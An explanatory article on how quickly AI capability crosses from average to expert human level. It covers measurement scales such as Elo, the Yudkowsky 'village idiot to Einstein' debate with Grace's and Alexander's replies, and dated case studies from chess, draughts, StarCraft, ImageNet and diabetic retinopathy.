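# How quickly AI capability could move from average human to expert human level

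## What do "average" and "expert" human level mean, and how is the distance between them measured?

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often ask how long a system that performs like an ordinary person will take to perform like the best person alive. Chess programs have already made this climb, and the dates are recorded. In 1984 the top program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list was the Novag Super Constellation, which ran on a 4-megahertz processor. It was rated 1631, roughly the strength of an ordinary club member who plays in tournaments. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a reconstruction of the computer record, dates the point when a program on a desktop PC passed the best humans to 2005, with Shredder 9 on a 1,200-megahertz machine. By that measure, the climb took 21 years. It took 13 if the endpoint is instead 1997, when IBM's supercomputer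 Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match.

The human range is the span of performance on a task from an untrained or ordinary person to the best person alive. Crossing time is the calendar time AI takes to move between two stated points in that range. The points must be stated because the crossing time depends a good deal on which ones are chosen, as the two answers for chess suggest.

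The crossing time determines how long people have to adjust between AI becoming useful and AI outperforming everyone. If it is twenty years, employers, legislators and safety researchers can watch mid-level systems at work, see what goes wrong and respond. If it is eight months, AI can go from being worth employing to outperforming every human within one budget year.

### Average among whom?

The average human is the median person in a stated group, who does better than half its members. The phrase has no fixed meaning until someone names the group.

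One meaning of "average" is the median among all adults. In June 2024, the polling firm YouGov asked 1,105 US adult citizens about chess. About 43% did not know how to play, 34% knew the rules but did not play, 17% played occasionally and 4% played regularly. If skill follows that order, the median American adult knows the rules but does not play. A program matches such a person almost as soon as it can play a legal game. The first complete chess program, from about 1957, may already have played at a beginner's rating of 800, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) by AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting. AI Impacts warns that its sources for the early years are weak.

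Chess federation members are a different population. Among the 65,455 rated members of the United States Chess Federation, the median rating was a little above 1000, or closer to 1270 without scholastic members (USCF, 2004). The international federation, FIDE, has a stronger pool still. Thimons (2025), in *Tidy Tuesday*, found a median of 1715 among 201,015 players on FIDE's August 2025 list. That list excludes everyone rated below 1400, so its "average" player is the average only of players rated 1400 or higher.

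A domain expert is a trained specialist working in their own field, such as a PhD chemist answering chemistry questions or, in chess, a grandmaster, who holds the game's highest title. Chess.com's *Chess Stats* page reports 1,866 living grandmasters, of whom 1,306 were active in August 2025. A top performer is one of the best in the world at the task, such as the chess player Magnus Carlsen, who led the FIDE rating list at 2839.

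| Comparison group | Median rating | Best rating in the same pool | Gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US federation members, 2004 | about 1040 | 2800–2899 | about 1,800 |
| US members without scholastic players, 2004 | about 1270 | 2800–2899 | about 1,600 |
| FIDE-rated players, 2025 | 1715 | 2839 | 1,124 |
| Active grandmasters, 2025 | 2484 | 2839 | 355 |

The two US medians are interpolated between rating bands, and US ratings do not convert exactly to FIDE ratings. Even so, the median American member is about five times as far from the top as the median grandmaster is. The table also shows that reaching expert level is different from reaching the top. A program rated level with the median grandmaster is an expert, but it is still 355 points below Carlsen, out of the 1,124 points between him and the median FIDE player.

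The other thresholds also vary by source. AI Impacts puts a beginner at 800, while Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, suggests around 1000. AI Impacts dates the end of the crossing to 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902, compared with Kasparov's 2851. Using Deep Blue's victory instead would shorten the crossing by nine years, but AI Impacts rejects that endpoint because winning one match does not establish a higher rating than the loser's.

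Comparisons across tasks are similarly imprecise. In its other case studies, AI Impacts (2020) gives about 50 years for chess and 3 years for image classification, but the chess figure runs from beginner to superhuman and the image figure from untrained human to trained human. Some of the difference arises because the chess figure extends to a higher level of performance.

### Raw scores, percentiles, standard deviations and Elo

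Outside games, the usual measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A human baseline is a measured human score on the same test. In ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising the contents of photographs, a system must choose the right label from 1,000 options. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a survey of several such skills, reports a human error rate of 5.1%. It gives the best programs' error rates as 28% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012, 4.94% in February 2015 and 3.6% that December.

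A raw score like this is hard to interpret as a distance. The last step on that list is only 1.3 percentage points, compared with 11.6 points over the first two years, yet it removed more than a quarter of the remaining errors. Scores also have a ceiling, so two systems that answer every question correctly get the same score, even if one would do much better on harder questions. And about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, so near the top a score partly measures agreement with wrong labels.

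The baseline deserves as much suspicion as the score. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats twice the human error rate as "beginner" and half of it as "superhuman", which makes both lines multiples of a single measured figure. For poker the survey found that researchers had tested programs almost exclusively against professionals and other programs. The finishing line of a crossing is then well documented and the starting line is a guess. (Some tests for language models do now come with several human tiers, from non-specialists to experts.)

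A percentile replaces the score with a rank, so someone at the 99th percentile does better than 99% of the group. Developers like to report ranks because they are comparable across tests. But ranks don't measure the gaps in score between people ranked next to each other, which can be very large at the top of a distribution.

Standard deviations (SD), a unit of spread, show differences among top performers that percentiles compress. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, the 50th percentile is the average, the 99th is about 2.3 SD above it, and a one-in-a-million person is about 4.75 SD above it. The step from the 50th to the 99th percentile therefore covers 2.3 SD, and the step from there to one in a million covers another 2.4. A percentile chart gives 49 of its 100 points to the first step and less than one to the second, so an AI system whose line rises steeply and then flattens at 99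 may be improving as fast as ever. The human range extends beyond one in a million, since about 8,000 people alive are at or above that level.

The SD can also mislead, because real groups don't always follow a bell curve. If the US federation's ratings in 2004 had been normally distributed, about 44% of the distance from the median to the best player would have been above the 99th percentile. The actual figure was about 30%. The FIDE list departs from a bell curve in the other direction. Its SD is 225 points, which puts Carlsen 5 SD above the median, while the best member of a normally distributed group of that size would be about 4.4 SD above it. Part of that excess arises because the list leaves out everyone below 1400, which shrinks the SD and so increases the number of SDs between Carlsen and the median. The SD, like the average, also depends on the group, so "3 SD above average" is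 a different level of skill among all adults than among professionals.

Elo ratings, the chess numbers used so far, start from results between players and need no test at all. The scale takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. The Irish Chess Union gives the same rule in the ICU's *Basic Rating Formulae*, together with the update that follows each event: the new rating is the old one plus a constant times the difference between the actual and the expected score. For a gap of 400 points the exponent is −1, 10 to the power −1 is 0.1, and 1/1.1 comes to 0.91. The stronger player should take about 91 points from 100 games and the weaker player 9, a ratio of ten to one. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio by ten, so a gap of 800 means a hundred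 to one. Carlsen, 355 points above the median grandmaster, should score about 89%.

Elo is useful for measuring a crossing from average to expert because a 200-point gap predicts the same score among beginners as among champions, and the scale has no ceiling. Gaps can also be added. If a beginner is rated 800, the median FIDE player is 915 points higher and Carlsen another 1,124 above that, so the upper gap is about 1.2 times the lower one. Rating points show where the median player stands between the other two better than odds do, because odds multiply instead of adding. Some people convert the gaps into odds, about 190 to one for the lower and 650 to one for the upper, and wrongly conclude that the upper gap is more than three times as large.

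Elo ratings are still an imperfect measure. In its rating regulations, FIDE (2023) describes the scale as arbitrary and uses a printed table instead of the formula. For a 400-point gap, the table gives the favourite an expected score of 0.92, close to the formula's 0.91. An older handbook text, FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, treats the formula as an approximation to the table. Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, examined 1.54 million FIDE-rated games from 2007 to 2010 and found that favourites scored only 88.2% in the 836 games with a gap of exactly 400 points. He found the same shortfall across the data and concluded that the true difference in strength was about 83% of the rating difference. If that still holds, the 1,124-point gap between the median FIDE player and Carlsen represents a true difference of about 940 points.

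Ratings are meaningful only within the pool of players who produced them, and that pool changes over time. Lichess' *FIDE Ratings Revisited* describes a general deflation of FIDE ratings between March 2024 and June 2025, and in Thimons's data the average fell by 1.2 points between August and September 2025 alone. A more awkward problem for AI is that programs mostly earn their ratings against other programs. Rybka's 2902 comes from the Swedish computer list and Kasparov's 2851 from FIDE's, and Sonas had questioned years earlier whether the Swedish ratings were too high. An error of 50 points could shift the date when AI passed a given human level by a year or more, but it would not reduce a gap of decades to months.

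### Skill, resources and time

All four scales measure a difference in performance, but people who call the gap between average and expert large or small may instead mean the difference in the resources needed to build the two systems, or the calendar time between them. In the chess case, the gap was about 1,200 Elo points in performance, a 300-fold increase in processor clock speed, and 21 years. None of these numbers can be calculated from another without further information. The argument that ordinary people and geniuses are close together on the scale of intelligence is about performance, so it can't be used by itself to predict when AI will reach expert level.

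Forecasters of modern AI track computation more closely than any other resource. Developers train a model by running it on many examples and adjusting its millions or billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. Researchers also find methods that get the same result from fewer operations, and effective compute adjusts the count to include these gains. For example, if a laboratory trains a model with 10^24 operations and a year later has a method twice as efficient, a second run of 10^24 operations counts as 2 × 10^24 of effective compute.

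The resource distance is then the factor by which effective compute has to grow to lift a system from one human level to another, and the time follows by division:

crossing time = resource distance ÷ rate at which resources grow

Because effective compute grows exponentially, the distance and the growth rate both have to be measured in multiplicative units, such as doublings or factors of ten. If expert performance takes 100 times the effective compute of average performance, the distance is two factors of ten. Covering that distance takes two years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and between six and seven years if it doubles every year.

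The chess record illustrates this division, though programs of that era used their computation while playing, not in training. A 300-fold rise in clock speed is a little over eight doublings, or one every two and a half years over the 21 years. If clock speed had doubled every year, programs would have crossed the same gap in skill between a club player and Kasparov in about eight years. Clock speed understates the distance because the later processor did more work per cycle and programmers had two decades to improve their methods.

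The assumption of a steady growth rate is often poor when the distance is long. If growth speeds up or slows down, we can estimate the time by adding each year's growth until the total equals the distance. Better algorithms can be counted either as a shorter distance in raw computation or as faster growth in effective compute, but an estimate that does both counts the same progress twice.

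## Are ordinary people and geniuses close together on the scale of intelligence?

The best-known argument for a short crossing time comes from a graph that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, often drew in lectures. He described it in *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay on the site Read the Sequences. He starts with the scale people use in everyday life, a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. He then draws a much longer line. A mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near its left end, and it continues far to the right of them.

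Yudkowsky puts the village idiot and Einstein side by side on his scale of intelligence because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. He supposes that only minor genetic differences separate them, and thinks the chimpanzee's brain is much further away in design. His scale has no units or numbers to measure this distance. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the scale at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein belonged far to the right. Yudkowsky answered that the right-hand side should be kept for things like a planet-sized computer, though he conceded that examples from science fiction prove nothing.

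Turning the drawing into a forecast takes two more steps. First, if the two brains have nearly the same design, little engineering should separate a machine that thinks like the village idiot from one that thinks like Einstein. Second, developers working at any steady pace should then cover that gap almost at once. Scott Alexander gave hypothetical dates for this in a 2017 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. He wrote that if AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it could, for all anyone knows, match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

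### Room above humans and time between them

People have used the drawing to support both the claim that minds far more capable than Einstein's are possible and the claim that AI will move quickly from the level of ordinary people to Einstein's. Neither claim implies the other. Even if far more capable minds are possible, AI could still take forty years to reach Einstein's level. AI could also get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's in a month, even if Einstein was close to the limit of what any mind can do.

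Most of Yudkowsky's essay is about the first claim. He points out that human brains evolved for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat, and that a person with trillions of synapses must concentrate fully to multiply two three-digit numbers. These limits are a good reason to think a machine could do much better, but they have no bearing on how long it would take to pass through the range of human ability.

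The philosopher Nick Bostrom adopted the picture in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a remark quoted on organism.earth, he says that in a less parochial view a dumb and a clever person have "nearly indistinguishable minds". Bostrom uses the comparison to convey how large the advantages of machines over brains could be, and so how much room there could be above human intelligence. He also concludes that building a machine as smart as the village idiot will almost certainly take longer than improving it from there to well beyond any human. This conclusion concerns only the relative lengths of the two stages, so it would hold even if the first took sixty years and the second took twenty.

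*Plenty of Room Above Us*, a web essay from 2011, doesn't separate the claim that intelligence can go far above the human level from the claim that AI will pass through the human level quickly. It describes the human level as a "narrow, accidental, temporary marker" that evolution set through constraints such as slow neurons and the width of the birth canal. It then quotes the writer Vernor Vinge, who, when asked whether computers will ever be as smart as humans, answered "Yes, but only briefly". The essay's supporting evidence, that machines can pass signals about four million times faster than human nerve fibres do, supports the first claim. The second claim needs separate evidence, and the only evidence offered is that human brains are alike.

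### The broken rocket car

Grace (2015) argues in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* that even if two brains are similar, engineering the step from one to the other may not be easy. She asks readers to imagine a yard of rocket cars that all look the same, though some go several hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. An enthusiast is building a car at home that is slower than any of them. He concludes that once it reaches two miles an hour it will soon go very fast, because the slow cars in the yard are so similar to the fast ones.

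The enthusiast is wrong because a slow rocket car may just be a fast one with a broken fuel tank. A mechanic can restore its speed in an afternoon because somebody has already done the design work. The home-made car lacks that design, and Grace compares the work remaining to two centuries of progress. Human brains may differ in the same way, with a genius having a good copy of the human design and other people having copies with more faults. AI developers don't have the design, so they can infer little about the work ahead from the small difference between two copies.

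Grace gives dead brains as an extreme example. A dead brain can closely resemble a living one, and AI surpassed the abilities of dead people long ago, yet nobody took that as a sign that it was about to surpass living people. A reader objected that a dead brain lacks electrical activity, which matters most. Grace agreed and said this was her point, since clever and unintelligent brains must also differ in important ways that are not visible in their large-scale structure.

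The second part of her reply explains why people would differ in ability even if the human brain were extremely hard to improve. In every generation, copying errors add harmful mutations to human DNA, and natural selection removes some of them because the carriers have slightly fewer children. The number settles where the additions and removals balance. In the simplest textbook model, if each child acquires U new harmful mutations, and each mutation cuts a person's expected number of offspring by a fraction s, then the average person carries

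n = U / s

harmful mutations. Suppose, for illustration, that each child acquires one and that each costs 1% of offspring. Then n is 100, and chance alone will leave most people with somewhere between 80 and 120. If some of these mutations impair thinking, people with fewer of them will tend to be cleverer. The difficulty of designing a better brain appears nowhere in the calculation, so the spread in human ability can't reveal it.

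Grace allows that human variation would be informative if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly better brain. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* mentions other findings that would help. For example, if people became substantially smarter when their brains spent more energy on thinking, that would suggest that scaling up a mind brings large gains. Without such findings, Grace's reply removes a reason to expect a fast crossing but gives no reason to expect a slow one.

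The reader who objected about dead brains also asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of the same design. Grace answered that the best existing AI is by definition the best anyone has designed, and that it would be strange if so much effort in the field had produced a good design but only broken copies. This answer has held up less well than the rest. Developers of language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, often get a more capable model by training much the same design with more data and computation. That is closer to improving the copy than the design, and its cost depends on how much extra computation is needed to reach each human level.

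The anatomical test also makes the distance from mouse to Einstein look tiny. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog that first carried Yudkowsky's essay, pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. The commenter meant this as a stronger version of Yudkowsky's point. But if the test puts a mouse next to Einstein, it gives no reason to think that AI will cross the human range any faster than it climbs from mouse to human.

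### How far apart are people's results?

Performance can be measured more directly than design. AI Impacts argues that the human range is wide compared with the range below it. It cites a 1957 study in which the physicist William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one sitting of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Both groups were already more able than most people, so the gap between the best of them and the median adult is presumably even wider.

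AI Impacts warns that these differences may be due in large part to learning, non-cognitive skills, or a mixture of abilities that are only loosely correlated. If Shockley's best researchers were ahead mainly because of what they had studied and practised, then their brains could be as similar as Yudkowsky supposes, and AI that learned quickly from the same material might close the gap quickly.

A tenfold gap in output also doesn't require a tenfold gap in any single ability. If finishing a research paper takes six skills whose effects multiply, someone who is 50% better at each will finish about 11 times as many papers (1.5^6). The Putnam scores can't show how the human range compares with the distance from mouse to human, because a mouse would score zero, the same as a third of the entrants.

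Running isn't a cognitive task, but it shows more clearly that similar designs can differ greatly in performance. Runners' bodies have nearly identical designs, yet by AI Impacts' figures, the fastest people run 100 metres about twice as fast as mediocre runners, and a mile four times as fast.

### If brains are so alike, why did programs climb so slowly?

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, but he found it less so after reading AI Impacts' evidence that programs took decades to get from mediocre to world-class play in chess and other games. In his 2017 essay, he tries to explain how human brains could be so alike and programs still take so long to match the best players.

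Alexander first considered Grace's explanation based on harmful mutations. Such mutations explain why people differ in intelligence, but he thought they didn't explain the relative sizes of the gaps. The difference between a mouse and an average person still seems far greater than that between an average person and Einstein, so most of AI's improvement should still come before it reaches the human range.

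Alexander then suggested that brains may be so specialised that most people can hardly use them for chess. A brain solves complicated equations in milliseconds to catch a ball, but most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. He compares this to a child whose parents have locked her expensive gaming computer so that it only runs Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. If she needs a calculator, she has to build one out of blocks, and it manages only a couple of operations a second however fast the computer is. A poor chess player would be in her position, while a grandmaster would have found a way to use more of the brain's computing power.

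This explanation predicts a wide human range in skills people did not evolve for, and a narrow one in seeing and moving. AI Impacts' figures of 50 years for chess and 3 for image classification fit the prediction, although the two figures use different endpoints. Alexander offered driving as a counterexample. Driving relies on recognising objects and coordinating movement, but he believed self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and best human drivers. This was his impression of one task in 2017, so it weakens the explanation but does not refute it.

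Alexander also considered that AI might never really be at a human level. A program can be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, with an average that happens to fall within the human range. In chess, for example, human players could still exploit weaknesses in programs long after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Alexander was puzzled that the average fell within the human range so often. One of his readers had a good explanation, that people only compare humans with computers at tasks where both have a chance of winning. Nobody holds contests in compiling spreadsheets, which computers would easily win, or in charming voters, which humans would. If that is right, many of the recorded cases in which AI took a long time to cross the human range partly reflect which contests people chose to hold.

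Alexander's last candidate explanation is that the drawing is wrong and the human range is immense. He imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Harmful mutations could then create large differences between people, because even someone far below Einstein would still be well above every other animal. If AI took five years to reach the chimpanzee's 20 points and kept gaining 4 points a year, it would need another 20 years to match the average person and 25 more to match Einstein.

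The table uses invented numbers to show how much depends on the way AI progresses along the scale. It divides the climb from mouse to Einstein in two ways, one for AI that gains the same number of points every year and one for AI whose score doubles at regular intervals.

| Step | Points gained | Share of the time with equal yearly gains | Share of the time with regular doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
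| Mouse to chimpanzee | 10 | 5% | 23% |
| Chimpanzee to village idiot | 30 | 16% | 31% |
| Village idiot to average person | 50 | 26% | 23% |
| Average person to Einstein | 100 | 53% | 23% |

If AI capability grows by the same amount each year, the last step takes more than half the time. If it doubles at regular intervals, the last step takes no longer than the step from mouse to chimpanzee. So a wide range of human intelligence doesn't by itself imply that AI will cross it slowly, just as similar brains don't imply that AI will cross it quickly.

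Alexander looked at data on brain size and found the same ambiguity. Encephalization quotient, which relates brain size to body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The ratio of chimpanzees to mice (five) is larger than the ratio of humans to chimpanzees (three), but the absolute gap is smaller (2 units compared with 5). Among 46 adult men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, compared with 275 to 500 for chimpanzees. The men's brains therefore differed by up to 450 cubic centimetres, and the smallest was 550 larger than the largest chimpanzee brain. Alexander considers brain size a very weak guide to intelligence, and these figures do little more than leave his explanation possible.

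Alexander also saw that an immense human range would be bad news in one respect. If evolution made our ancestors so much more intelligent in so short a time, then intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, much as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen. AI could then improve a great deal quickly. In 2017 he thought this didn't match the way AI was progressing, because each better chess program or self-driving car took a lot of work.

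### Yudkowsky's reassessment

In 2025 someone wrote on X that Yudkowsky's chart, which shows a tiny gap between a village idiot and Einstein, had turned out to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied that he had underestimated the distance, at least partly out of "youthful idealism". This puzzled some readers, who had taken the chart to be about the space above Einstein. He confirmed that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like an Einstein, not about the space above.

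Yudkowsky made two points in his own defence. The first was that the stretch in question had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey. Seven per cent of 75 years is a little over five years. That is a small share, which fits the drawing's long approach and short crossing, but it is much longer than Alexander's one day. The figure also covers only the time elapsed so far, and Yudkowsky did not say the climb was finished.

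It is also uncertain when AI reached the village idiot's level. Yudkowsky added that it had arguably done so only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024, so the crossing from there to Einstein would have been going on for about a year. Another reader of the drawing had treated GPT-2, from 2019, as roughly a chimpanzee and GPT-4, from 2023, as already above the village idiot. On those placements, the step from chimpanzee to village idiot took about four years, and the much shorter step to Einstein should have ended within a year or so of GPT-4, but it did not. On Yudkowsky's dates, whether the drawing is wrong depends on what happened after 2025 and on what would count as an Einstein.

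His second point was that he had won a bet on the matter. He didn't name the bet, but it was very probably the one recorded in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had argued with Yudkowsky in 2021 about whether an AI system would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, between 2022 and 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In July 2025 OpenAI claimed a gold-medal-level result. Willison quotes the conditions in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025): two 4.5-hour exam sessions, no tools or internet access, and proofs in ordinary language. According to a later comment under the bet, a prediction market on the question then resolved to yes, with Christiano confirming.

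The win is weaker evidence about crossing time than Yudkowsky's reply suggests. The bet was about when AI would reach one high level in one field, not how long it would take to get there from the level of an ordinary student. Yudkowsky also considered a gold medal unlikely, at 16%, though Christiano's figure was only 8%. Christiano proposed scoring the bet in bits, and because Yudkowsky's probability was twice his, he put the credit for a Yudkowsky win at one bit.

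Christiano wrote beforehand that a gold medal would be little evidence about deep facts of intelligence. He also thought it would be little evidence about whether progress is gradual in crowded fields, because few people had invested in proving theorems by machine. But he said it might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI capability, from 30% to 50%. By his account, the result was therefore some evidence for Yudkowsky's general outlook but only weak evidence for the drawing.

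### Knowledge, imitation and the missing slowdown

Participants then argued about why the climb had been slower than the drawing implied. One suggested that performance depends on both intelligence and knowledge, and that a lot of knowledge can make up for limited intelligence. Language models have been trained on far more text than anyone could read, including many step-by-step procedures for solving problems, and this may hide how limited their reasoning is. If adding knowledge improves performance less than adding intelligence does, models that rely on knowledge would move through the human range slowly, even if geniuses and ordinary people are close together in intelligence.

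One possible test is to measure how many examples a system needs to learn something new. People seem to need far fewer than game programs do. A person's Elo rating at chess or Go improves far more over 1,000 games than a program's does. But another participant replied that developers have had little reason to make these programs learn from fewer games, because a program can easily generate more by playing itself. The programs' networks are also perhaps 100 times smaller than language models, which are themselves 10 to 100 times smaller than human brains, and larger networks learn more from the same data. It is also unclear whether intelligence can be separated from knowledge. Experiments comparing human infants with chimpanzees find that the infants stand out more for copying other people than for solving problems, so much of what we call human intelligence may be skill at acquiring knowledge.

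The other explanation is that most training data comes from ordinary people. Developers first train a language model to predict text that people have written. This takes it from random numbers to something like ordinary human performance within months, because the internet is full of ordinary human writing. Going further is harder because writing by outstanding people is scarce and rarely records the thinking behind a result. Developers must therefore rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a reward for success. The participant who proposed this explanation considered that a less efficient use of computation. On this view, progress naturally slows around the ordinary human level for systems that imitate people, but a different kind of AI might not slow there.

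If so, progress should have slowed once models reached ordinary human performance. A critic replied that the measurements show no slowdown. The critic said that the length of the tasks models can complete had grown at least as fast after GPT-4 as before, and that each tenfold increase in computation had continued to bring a similar gain in performance.

The defender of the imitation account replied that he was comparing progress within a training run with progress after it. Within one run, a model goes from nothing to roughly human level just by using more computation. After that, each further advance requires people to do new research, which takes years. A steady trend from one model to the next doesn't contradict this, because every model on the trend has already been through the fast part. But the reply makes the explanation harder to test on language models, since nearly all of them start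 from human text. Game-playing programs are more useful here, because some learned from records of human games and others learned without them.

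## How long did AI take to pass from beginner to champion in chess and other narrow tasks?

AI took between 3 and about 50 years to go from a low human level to a high one in the narrow tasks where researchers have dated its progress. A narrow task here is one for which developers build a separate system that does nothing else. Most of the dates come from AI Impacts, whose researchers looked for the first year a program performed like a beginner and the first year one matched the best human result they could find.

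| Task | Start | End | Years | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Rated above the best human, 2006 | 49 | Early ratings have no traceable source |
| English draughts | Beginner, between 1956 and 1961 | About level with the world champion, 1994 | 33–38 | Dates come mostly from Wikipedia |
| StarCraft | Beats a newcomer, 1998 | Beats a strong professional, 2018 | 20 | Start rests on private conversations |
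| ImageNet photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 | Six people supply both human baselines |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below eye specialists, 1996 | Level with them, 2016 | 10 or 20 | Covers only the top of the human range |

### Chess at 37 points a year

In its overview of human ability, AI Impacts estimated that chess programs took roughly 40 years to climb from 1300 to 2800 Elo, or about 37 points a year. The figures come from a chart that L. Stephen Coles seems to have drawn before 1993, so the last part was a projection, though a fairly accurate one.

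The project's later case study gives a similar speed, with ratings rising from 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, or 43 points a year. AI Impacts took the 800 from a chart in Hans Moravec's 1999 book *Robot*, which gives no source for it, while Coles rates a machine above 1000 in about 1950. An error of 200 points in the starting rating would change the crossing time by about five years.

Chess programs also improved faster after 1984. Their top rating rose about 31 points a year between 1957, when it was 800, and 1984, when the Novag Super Constellation was rated 1631. It then rose about 58 points a year until Rybka in 2006. Programs kept improving after they passed the best human, and the top program had reached 3558 by July 2020, a gain of 47 points a year since Rybka.

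Because programs improved faster at higher ratings, a forecaster who measures from strong amateur level gets a much shorter time to champion level than one who measures from beginner level. The table below divides the rating points left to reach 2800 by each rate of improvement. It omits the faster rate for the beginner because programs didn't improve that fast at low ratings.

| Starting point | Rating | Years to 2800 at 37.5 points a year | Years at 58 points a year |
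|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 800 | 53 | – |
| Median FIDE player | 1715 | 29 | 19 |
| Strong amateur | 2000 | 21 | 14 |
| Median active grandmaster | 2484 | 8 | 5 |

In those decades, a chess program chose its move by listing its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those, and so on to a certain depth. It then scored the final positions and worked back to the move with the best guaranteed result. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so searching one move deeper means examining about 35 times as many positions. Depth therefore increases by a fixed amount each time computing power is multiplied by a fixed factor. A reader of Slate Star Codex used this to explain why exponentially faster computers gave only steady progress at first.

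Better search methods, like faster chips, let programs look further ahead. Alpha-beta pruning, the standard technique, lets a program stop examining a move once it finds a reply that makes that move worse than one it has already examined. At best this cuts the multiplier from 35 to about 6, its square root, so the same computer can look twice as far ahead. Human experts prune far more drastically, dismissing most moves at a glance. Another reader recalled that in the early decades, programs built on that kind of judgement lost badly to brute-force programs.

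By a rough estimate, higher clock speeds account for at most two-fifths of the roughly 1,200 Elo points gained between 1984 and 2005. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, put the gain from each doubling of hardware at 30 to 60 points, so the eight or so doublings of clock speed in that period would account for 250 to 490 points. The rest came from better software and other improvements in the chips.

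### Draughts and StarCraft

The draughts dates are less certain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* relies mostly on Wikipedia, where its author, Katja Grace, found several discrepancies. Christopher Strachey wrote the first program, which ran in 1951. Arthur Samuel showed a better one on television in 1956. The evidence that it played at beginner level or above includes a story that IBM's share price rose fifteen points after the company demonstrated the program to shareholders. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion, although he didn't win that title until 1966.

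The end date is also uncertain. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, and took the title when he withdrew with pancreatic cancer. It never beat him in a completed match. Still, no reasonable choice of start and end dates would shorten the interval from three decades to a few years.

StarCraft is a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time, without seeing most of what the opponent is doing. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, says AI took about 21 years to pass from beginner to champion, though his dates are 20 years apart. He starts in 1998, when the game came out, because private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs for tournaments gave him the impression that a program could have beaten a newcomer right away.

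The 20-year period ends on 19 December 2018, when AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 at StarCraft II, a sequel to the game used for the starting date (DeepMind, 2019). Komincz had apparently finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. Korzekwa adds that AlphaStar compares less well with people if it can't give commands faster than they can. Even after a later version reached the game's Grandmaster rank in 2019, between 50 and 100 people could still beat it, according to HotHardware's *DeepMind’s AlphaStar AI Achieves StarCraft II Grandmaster*, so the 20 years cover progress to expert level but not to the level of the top players.

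AlphaStar's training was much faster than the field's progress. Fortune (2019) reported that DeepMind trained it for 44 days on 384 specialised chips, during which it played the equivalent of 200 years of games. Two decades therefore seems a poor guide to what a well-funded team can do, although the 44 days exclude the time the researchers spent working out how to train it. They had to invent a "league" in which some copies of the program specialised in exploiting the weaknesses of others, and David Silver, a DeepMind researcher, said their earlier methods would have been much slower. AlphaStar also learned from a database of human games, so it didn't have to discover the basics.

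### Photographs and eye scans

Of the tasks in the table, AI crossed the human range fastest on ImageNet, where the human baselines also rest on the least data. ImageNet's usual scoring rule gives a person or program five guesses at what is in each photograph. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based the untrained level on five people, the researchers and a few friends, who had no time limit. They scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. The trained level is the 94.9% scored by the better of two annotators who had practised on a few hundred images. Nobody labels ImageNet photographs as a career, so we don't know how well a talented person could do after years of practice.

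The program AlexNet passed the median of the five in 2012, with an error rate of 15.3%, and another program passed the annotator in 2015, with 4.5%. Starting from the worst of the five instead of the median would lengthen this interval by at most about a year. Starting from the best would shorten it, because AlexNet made more errors than that person.

Image programs took at least 14 years to reach the untrained human level, counting from a pioneering system from 1998. They spent far longer below the human range than inside it, as Yudkowsky's drawing predicts. Chess programs showed the opposite pattern, since the first complete one may already have played as well as a beginner.

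Specialists use photographs to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes. Johnson (2018) concludes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* that AI took around ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, but the dates she gives run from 1996 to 2016, a span of twenty years.

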